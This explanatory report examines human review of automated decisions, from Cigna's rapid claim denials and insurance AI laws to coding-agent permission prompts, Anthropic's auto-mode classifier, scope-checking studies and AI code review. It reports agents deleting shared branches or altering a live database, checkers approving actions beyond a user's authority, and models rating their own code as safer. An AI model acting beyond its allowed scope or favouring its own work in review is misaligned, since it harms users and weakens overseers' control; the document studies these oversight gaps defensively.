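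More time alone wouldn't make the doctor's signature a real check. A doctor who sees only two codes that don't match learns nothing new by looking at them for longer. The patient's file may explain the mismatch. ProPublica describes Nick van Terheyden, a physician whose own doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency and ordered a $350 blood test. The test confirmed it, but Cigna refused to pay. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor reviewed the case more slowly but still upheld the refusal, because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. He could hardly have documented one without a test. An outside reviewer reversed the decision seven months after the test.

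Suppose a real check takes ten minutes and costs $30 at the radiologist's rate. Checking all 300,000 denials would take 50,000 hours and cost $9 million. Suppose also that each denial saves the insurer $135, as Cigna projected for the nerve test, and that the doctor catches 80% of the wrong ones. Even if the insurer counts the patient's $135 as its own loss, the check pays for itself only if more than about 28% of denials are wrong. If the insurer doesn't count that loss, the check has no financial value to it, because each correction means paying another claim.

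Suppose a law requires the check, and 10% of the proposed denials are wrong. If the check costs $30 and corrects 80% of these errors, the insurer still denies 92% of the claims and saves about $94 per claim after paying the doctor, so it would keep denying claims, but with fewer mistakes. If a proper check cost $200, denying would lose money, and the insurer would do better to pay every claim without review, as Cigna once did. The law therefore can't force an insurer to spend more on checking a small claim than the claim is worth, because the insurer can always approve it.

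### State laws on denials

Seven US states passed laws in 2026 on how health insurers use AI in coverage decisions, bringing the total to more than a dozen, according to RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws* (2026). These laws generally let software approve care by itself but require a person for a refusal. This selective review by outcome limits the workload, since people have to look at only 6% of claims if software approves 94%. It also has people review the decisions where an error would harm the patient.

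The laws differ in what the person must do. National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026) compares four of them:

| State | In force from | What a refusal requires |
|---|---|---|
| Washington | 11 June 2026 | A licensed professional reviews the doctor's recommendation, the patient's history and the patient's circumstances |
| Iowa | 1 July 2026 | A qualified reviewer or clinical peer makes the decision, and AI is not its sole basis |
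| Georgia | 1 January 2027 | A clinical peer takes part in the review, and AI may not supersede their judgment |
| Utah | 1 January 2027 | The reviewer uses independent medical judgment and doesn't rely solely on anyone else's recommendation |

Washington's wording is the hardest to satisfy with a signature alone, because it lists the evidence the reviewer has to consider. A doctor who sees only a pair of codes hasn't looked at the patient's history. A ban on using AI as the "sole basis" is weaker by itself, since an insurer could argue that a doctor's quick agreement is a second basis. According to the American Medical Association, Arizona requires the medical director to review each denial individually, which would rule out signing 50 at once.

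Many of these laws wouldn't apply to PxDx. Washington's, Iowa's and Utah's rules concern prior authorisation, where the insurer decides before treatment whether it will pay, while PxDx reviews claims after treatment. There is some reason to treat the two differently, because a wrong refusal before treatment can leave the patient untreated, while a later one leaves a bill, though a $350 bill is still a serious loss for many patients. Arizona's law does cover claims. The plaintiffs suing Cigna also rely on a California provision under which only a licensed physician or a competent health professional may refuse care as medically unnecessary. California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024) applies that provision to "requests for authorization", so its use against PxDx may be open to dispute.

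None of the four laws in the table, as National Law Review summarises them, excuses an insurer because review is expensive or there are many claims. But the laws are hard to enforce. Washington makes insurers report the percentage of their prior authorisation denials that were made with help from AI, but a regulator can't tell from that figure whether the doctors read anything. A regulator would learn more from logs of which documents each reviewer opened, how long they spent, and how often they disagreed with the software, although a reviewer who never disagrees may be careless or may be working with very good software.

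### Three general rules on automated decisions

Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A refused loan would usually have such an effect. These decisions are allowed if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must still let the person give their side, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. Decisions that use health data face tighter limits, and generally need explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

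The EU's rule on automated decisions covers only those based "solely" on automated processing, so organisations have an incentive to add a human signature. European data protection authorities say that a token gesture doesn't count and that the person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score, even if somebody at the lender formally decides.

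Article 22 has no exception for cost or the number of customers. A company normally can't charge for the review, but it can refuse requests that are clearly unfounded or excessive. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed new wording that would let a company use the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness or select job applicants, to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. People must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The article also mentions the risk of automation bias. The oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. Article 14 doesn't require a person to check each decision, except in certain uses of biometric identification, where two people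 must confirm a match. A lender could satisfy the article with selective review and a trained supervisor who can switch the model off.

Organisations have longer to prepare than the original Act allowed. An amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 for those built into products, as Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* reports. The second group can include medical devices. The stated reason for the delay was that companies needed technical standards to work from. Once the duties apply, a company can't use cost as an excuse not to meet them, but a duty proportionate to risk leaves it room to choose a cheaper form of oversight.

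A Colorado law signed in May 2026 takes a different approach to cost. It covers software that materially influences important decisions about consumers. After an adverse outcome, the consumer can ask for "meaningful human review", but only to the extent that it is commercially reasonable (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

According to Holland & Knight (2026), a meaningful review requires a reviewer who has training and the authority to change the decision, considers the primary evidence, knows the system's inputs and limitations, and doesn't default to its output. Signing a denial in 1.2 seconds would clearly not qualify. But a company could argue that a review that meets this definition isn't commercially reasonable for a small decision. The lender can easily afford a $15 review of a $10,000 loan application, but the same review of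 a $30 credit limit might cost more than the lender earns from the customer. Stricter requirements make reviews more expensive, so the cost exception may cover more cases.

Also, only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, not consumers, and many industries are exempt, as the privacy group EPIC points out. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, delays it.

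| Rule | What it requires | Does cost or scale excuse an organisation? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Human intervention in significant automated decisions, usually on request | No |
| AI Act, Article 14 | A design that lets people oversee and stop the system | No, but oversight may be proportionate to risk |
| Colorado's 2026 law | A meaningful review on request after an adverse outcome | Yes, if review isn't commercially reasonable |

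These rules mostly require a person to be involved when somebody objects or something goes wrong, as Article 20(6) of the Digital Services Act does for complaints about content moderation. An organisation can therefore comply and still leave most of its decisions to software.

### Whether people are owed a human decision

Some people believe that anyone who is refused something important is owed a decision by a human being, whatever it costs. A person can listen to an explanation, notice a circumstance that the rules' writers didn't foresee, and answer for the outcome. On this view, van Terheyden had a complaint whether or not the refusal was correct, because software had sorted him into a category and nobody had considered his case. The break-even rule doesn't account for that complaint, since it counts only wrong decisions. If the complaint is valid, a human decision is a requirement like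 the hard limits on error described earlier, and an organisation must meet it before comparing costs.

Critics object that the right has drawbacks, often longer waits. Without AI, MASAI's readers would have needed about 80% more readings for the same women. Where radiologists are scarce, the extra readings delay everyone's results. The results can also be worse, since double reading without AI found 73.8% of cancers and reading with AI found 80.5%. Few women who knew these figures would want a right to double reading without AI.

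Human decisions are also inconsistent. Two doctors can disagree about the same claim, and the same doctor may decide it differently on another day, while software that matches codes gives the same answer every time. The legal scholar Aziz Huq has proposed replacing the right to a human decision with a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. That would direct the money towards accuracy, which an auditor can measure.

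Supporters can reply that consistency isn't worth much when the rule is wrong. A rule that refuses vitamin D tests to all patients without a documented deficiency is consistent, but it is wrong for every patient whose deficiency hasn't been found yet. Similarly, a well-calibrated model that is right about 95% of refusals still leaves one refused person in 20 with a legitimate grievance and nobody who can make an exception.

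Much of the disagreement disappears once we separate reading scans from deciding insurance claims. Whether a scan shows cancer is a question of fact, and a woman mainly wants the most accurate answer available. If software alone could give her that answer, she would lose little by not having a human reader, provided a doctor still explained the result and somebody was accountable for mistakes. The case for a human decision is much stronger in insurance, because whether a plan should pay for a test also involves judgement about what the patient is owed, and the insurer has money at stake. It is strongest for refusals, since hardly anyone demands human review when software approves a claim.

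Human review takes less staff time if it is offered only on request. Cigna once estimated that 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx denial. On 300,000 denials that is 15,000 appeals, which would take 7,500 hours at half an hour each, compared with 50,000 hours for a ten-minute check of every denial. But patients who don't appeal may still be dissatisfied. Former Cigna employees told ProPublica that many patients pay the bill to avoid the trouble of appealing. People who are very ill, or who don't understand the letter, are probably among the least likely to appeal. State laws that require a clinician for every refusal protect these patients even if they don't appeal.

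Delay is a harder problem, because even a careful decision may be useless if it comes too late. Van Terheyden could wait seven months for $350, but a patient who needs an operation can't. A law could require the insurer to approve any urgent request that no clinician has reviewed within, say, three days. The insurer would then pay for some unnecessary treatment, which would give it a reason to hire enough reviewers to avoid a backlog.

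## Software agents that ask for permission

Cigna's doctors signed denials in seconds, and many programmers have approved an AI agent's commands in much the same way. A coding agent is a program that carries out a request written in ordinary language, such as "fix the bug on the checkout page". It reads the files, edits the code, runs the tests and tries again if they fail. To do this, it issues commands to the computer, and a command can delete files, install software or change a live database.

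Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally asked for the user's permission before changing a file or running a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the kind of accident this was meant to prevent. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches, which are separate versions of the code, from a shared server. Another tried to restructure a database that a live service depended on.

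An agent that stops until the user approves is at level 5 on the ten-level scale, so the time spent on approvals grows with the number of commands. Suppose an agent needs an answer every two minutes, and each answer takes the programmer 15 seconds. One agent then takes seven and a half minutes of the programmer's time every hour, and four agents take half an hour. If the programmer goes into a meeting, all four stop within about two minutes.

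*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, who runs three or four sessions at once. One night the engineer left an agent working from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. If it had needed approval for each command, it would have stopped soon after 10.

### What 1,053 testers approved

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports how well people answer these prompts. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran. Anthropic gave the same commands to a classifier,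 a second AI model that decides whether to allow an action.

The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%) and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with session length.

Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole table:

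| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, or about 5%. Requiring approval from both the testers and the classifier would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The study has several limitations. The testers weren't protecting their own code, and a programmer whose company's database is at risk may read prompts more carefully. Because each tester saw one planted command, the experiment measured misses but not false alarms, so a tester who blocked everything would have had a perfect score. The fall from 17% to 5% compares different testers. Those who had already answered 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start, although a decline over time would fit the vigilance research. Anthropic also sells the product that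 uses the classifier.

People can do much better under other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these. They read plain-language descriptions, and more than a third of the actions they saw should have been blocked, while Anthropic's testers reviewed technical commands that were nearly all harmless.

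A command can also hide what it does. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a routine-looking prompt to run a setup script. Approving it allows whatever code the script contains, which even an attentive user can't judge from the prompt.

Anthropic's data from real use supports the result of its experiment, but less conclusively. In sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. An AI model graded the harm, and the two groups of users may have been doing different work.

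### Fewer, larger decisions

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. But when the agent first writes out a plan for the whole task and asks for approval, they reject 39% of the plans.

This suggests that people engage more with a question about the purpose of the work, which they understand, than with a long series of technical ones. Reviewing a plan can also take less time. Approving 60 commands at five seconds each takes five minutes, while reading one plan might take three.

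However, the two rates measure different things. Most commands are routine, so approving nearly all of them may be correct. A user who rejects a plan may prefer a different design, and may send the same plan back twice before accepting it. The comparison also reverses if we count rejections per task. At a 3% rejection rate, a task with 60 commands averages almost two rejections, while one plan averages 0.39. Neither rate measures how many dangerous proposals people catch. To measure that for plans, someone would have to plant errors in them, as the vendor did with commands.

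Yan's experiment casts doubt on whether fewer prompts are enough by themselves. In one version, a model approved eight of the harmless actions, so participants saw ten prompts, seven for actions that went too far. They blocked 53.9% of those seven, no better than the people who saw all 18 prompts. A larger reduction might still help. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues this with the example of five requests a day instead of 500, but it didn't study real reviewers.

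Many users had already stopped answering prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had either turned the checks off at some point or told the software to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Practitioners described their habits more favourably in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026). Of the 107 surveyed, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. Users who stop approving each step may still be watching. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites Anthropic data in which experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted the agent more often.

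### The classifier that replaced the prompt

In August 2026, Anthropic began making the classifier the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the classifier is the default for interactive sessions on every plan.

The agent can read files and edit most of those in its working folder without a check, partly because programmers can see and undo edits with version control. The user's own rules allow or block some other actions. The classifier reviews nearly everything else, including most shell commands and network requests. In the design that Anthropic first described, it gives a quick yes or no, leaning towards blocking, and reasons at length only about the actions it would block. Anthropic tested both stages on its employees' sessions:

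| | False alarms (10,000 ordinary actions) | Misses (52 actions that went too far) |
|---|---|---|
| Quick answer only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| With reasoning | 0.4% | 17% |

An agent that took 500 such actions would trigger about 43 false alarms with the quick answer alone, but only two with the second stage. The second stage also leads to more misses. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

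When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually finds a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking a person for approval. If the agent is running unattended, nobody can answer, so the blocked action doesn't run and the agent continues with other work. These limits bring in a person when an agent keeps attempting forbidden actions, or when the classifier keeps blocking actions that are appropriate for the project. They don't catch dangerous actions that the classifier allows.

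Each check has to wait for a model's response before the action runs, and uses extra tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* said the checks might slightly increase cost and delay. The company has since stopped charging individual and team subscribers for them, but the checks can still add to the bill for enterprise customers and others who pay by usage.

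Suppose one command in 10,000 is dangerous, a check by the classifier costs half a cent, and a programmer paid $60 an hour takes five seconds to answer a prompt, at a cost of about eight cents. At the catch rates in Anthropic's study, the prompt is worth its cost only if a dangerous command does more than about $6,100 of damage, while the classifier is worth its cost if the damage is more than about $56.

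Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. That advice is sound if the person really examines the change. A five-minute check by the same programmer costs $5. If one production change in 1,000 is dangerous and careful review catches 80% of those, the check is worth its cost when a dangerous change would do more than $6,250 in damage, and losing a customer database could easily cost more. Clicking "approve" after the classifier has allowed the action would add very little, judging by the six commands out of 116. An engineer at Gusto, a business software company, told Vorwerck about switching to another mode for such work and checking each step by hand.

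### What the request leaves out

The planted commands were clearly dangerous, but classifiers do much worse when an ordinary command is aimed at the wrong target. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the automatic checkers in three products on tasks such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose. The agent proposes deleting a colleague's files, and the checker approves.

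On the original requests, the checkers approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that went beyond what the user was entitled to change. Yang and colleagues then ran the same actions through the checkers again, with and without a sentence that stated the limits:

| Product | Actions beyond the limits | Approved without the sentence | Approved with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 24 | 67% | 8% |
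| Codex (OpenAI) | 84 | 92% | 20–26% |
| Qwen Code (Alibaba) | 35 | 80% | 20% |

Replacing the checker with a stronger model did not consistently improve results. This makes sense because 132 of the 143 actions broke a rule that was not in the request or in anything the agent had read. When the agents repeated the tasks with the limits stated, they proposed no actions outside those limits in 384 runs.

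The test tasks are deliberately ambiguous, so the approval rates are probably higher than in everyday use. Even so, the quickest way for a person to contribute here is to write a sentence at the start of each task. This takes a few seconds, however many commands follow, and the user may be the only one who knows whose files the agent is allowed to delete.

### More code than people can review

An agent usually submits its finished work as a pull request, a set of proposed changes that someone checks before it joins the main code. If agents no longer wait for permission, they finish more pull requests, and the backlog shifts from permission requests to code review.

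*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 196,212 pull requests at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer. The company roughly reached that goal ten months later, when AI had written about 90% of the pull requests. By then, the total number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level but the number of reviewers to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

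| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

Given the growth in volume, these shares imply that people commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before. Human effort rose, but far more slowly than the amount of code. The number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold, which fits the prediction that firms will deploy work they lack the resources to verify. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines.

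He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that engineers later reversed stayed flat, and bug fixes didn't become more likely after AI-written changes. Those measures can miss faults that take a long time to surface and code that becomes harder to maintain.

Estimates of the extra waiting time vary widely. At this company, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer from first human review to merging than others by the same author in the same month, after adjustment for size. That comparison leaves out any delay that affected all pull requests alike, and any wait before the first review. Industry figures include more of the queue:

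- Dubach, in *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved*, cites 2025 data from Faros AI on over 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, and review time rose by 91%.
- Nijat, in *PR Review Time Is Up 441%*, takes that figure from a 2026 report on 22,000 developers. The report also found 31% more pull requests merging with no review.
- Codacy's *AI Is Breaking Code Review* cites a 2026 benchmark by LinearB in which pull requests from agents waited 5.3 times as long for a reviewer to start.

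The longer wait before a review starts shows only that reviewers are busy or are putting AI changes off. Codacy, which sells code review tools, suggests that the wait means reviewers spend more time evaluating AI code, but it ends before they start the review.

### Which changes need a person

He and his colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which pull requests can go through without human review, and to monitor the code that people no longer read. Otherwise, the length of the queue determines what gets reviewed, and a change to the payment system may go unread because it arrived on a busy afternoon.

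Suppose a team receives 100 pull requests a day and has 12 hours a day to review them. Reading each for 15 minutes would take 25 hours. The team could instead have people read every change that affects payments, logins or customer data. If there are 30 of these and each takes 20 minutes, that uses 10 hours. In the other two hours, reviewers can check eight of the remaining 70 at random, or about 160 a month.

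Teams also reserve actions that affect other people for human review. The Nuro engineer checks each review the agent writes of a colleague's code, and a manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, doesn't let the agent send messages or emails without approval. By default, Claude Code's classifier blocks the agent from merging a pull request that no human has approved.

Code review has purposes beyond finding bugs. Osmani (2026) argues in *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works* that code authors should supply evidence that a change works, such as test results, and that reviewers should concentrate on risk, intent and accountability. Review also spreads knowledge of the code through a team. If nobody has read a change, it will take longer to repair when it fails.

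### AI reviewers and shared blind spots

An AI reviewer can read a pull request as soon as it arrives, for much less than an engineer's wages, and it doesn't get tired. At the company that He and colleagues studied, automated review covered most pull requests within months. Many of them would otherwise have had no review.

An AI reviewer's comments still take up people's time. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions from AI reviewers, compared with 56.5% of those from people. If an engineer on $60 an hour spends two minutes assessing each suggestion, each adopted suggestion costs about $12 of labour when it comes from an AI and about $3.50 when it comes from a person. Newer AI reviewers may make better suggestions, which a team can easily check by measuring its own adoption rate.

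The more serious objection is that an AI reviewer may miss the same errors as the agent that wrote the code. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models rated code changes as safer and more correct when the changes appeared to be their own work, though the models it tested are now old. Using a different model as the reviewer doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because it may make the same errors. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) describes a 2025 analysis of over 350 models. On one set of tests, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and more accurate models had more errors in common.

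Song also tested pairs of reviews on 30 pieces of AI-written work, including code and tutorials, with 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the model that had written the work found 42.7% of the errors. When a model from another company did one of the two reviews, they found 56.7%, about 21 more errors. Two reviews by the outside model did almost as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from the outside model being a better reviewer rather than from using two different models.

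Shared blind spots are a strong reason not to let one model write, review and approve code with no other check. They are a weaker reason to require a human reviewer for every change, because people can have the same blind spots as the model. In Anthropic's study, people caught a smaller share of the commands that the classifier missed than of those it blocked. A second check is more likely to find something new if it uses information the first lacked. Running the code in a test can reveal a fault that is hard to see by reading it, and an engineer who knows that a customer still uses an old feature can stop an agent from removing it.
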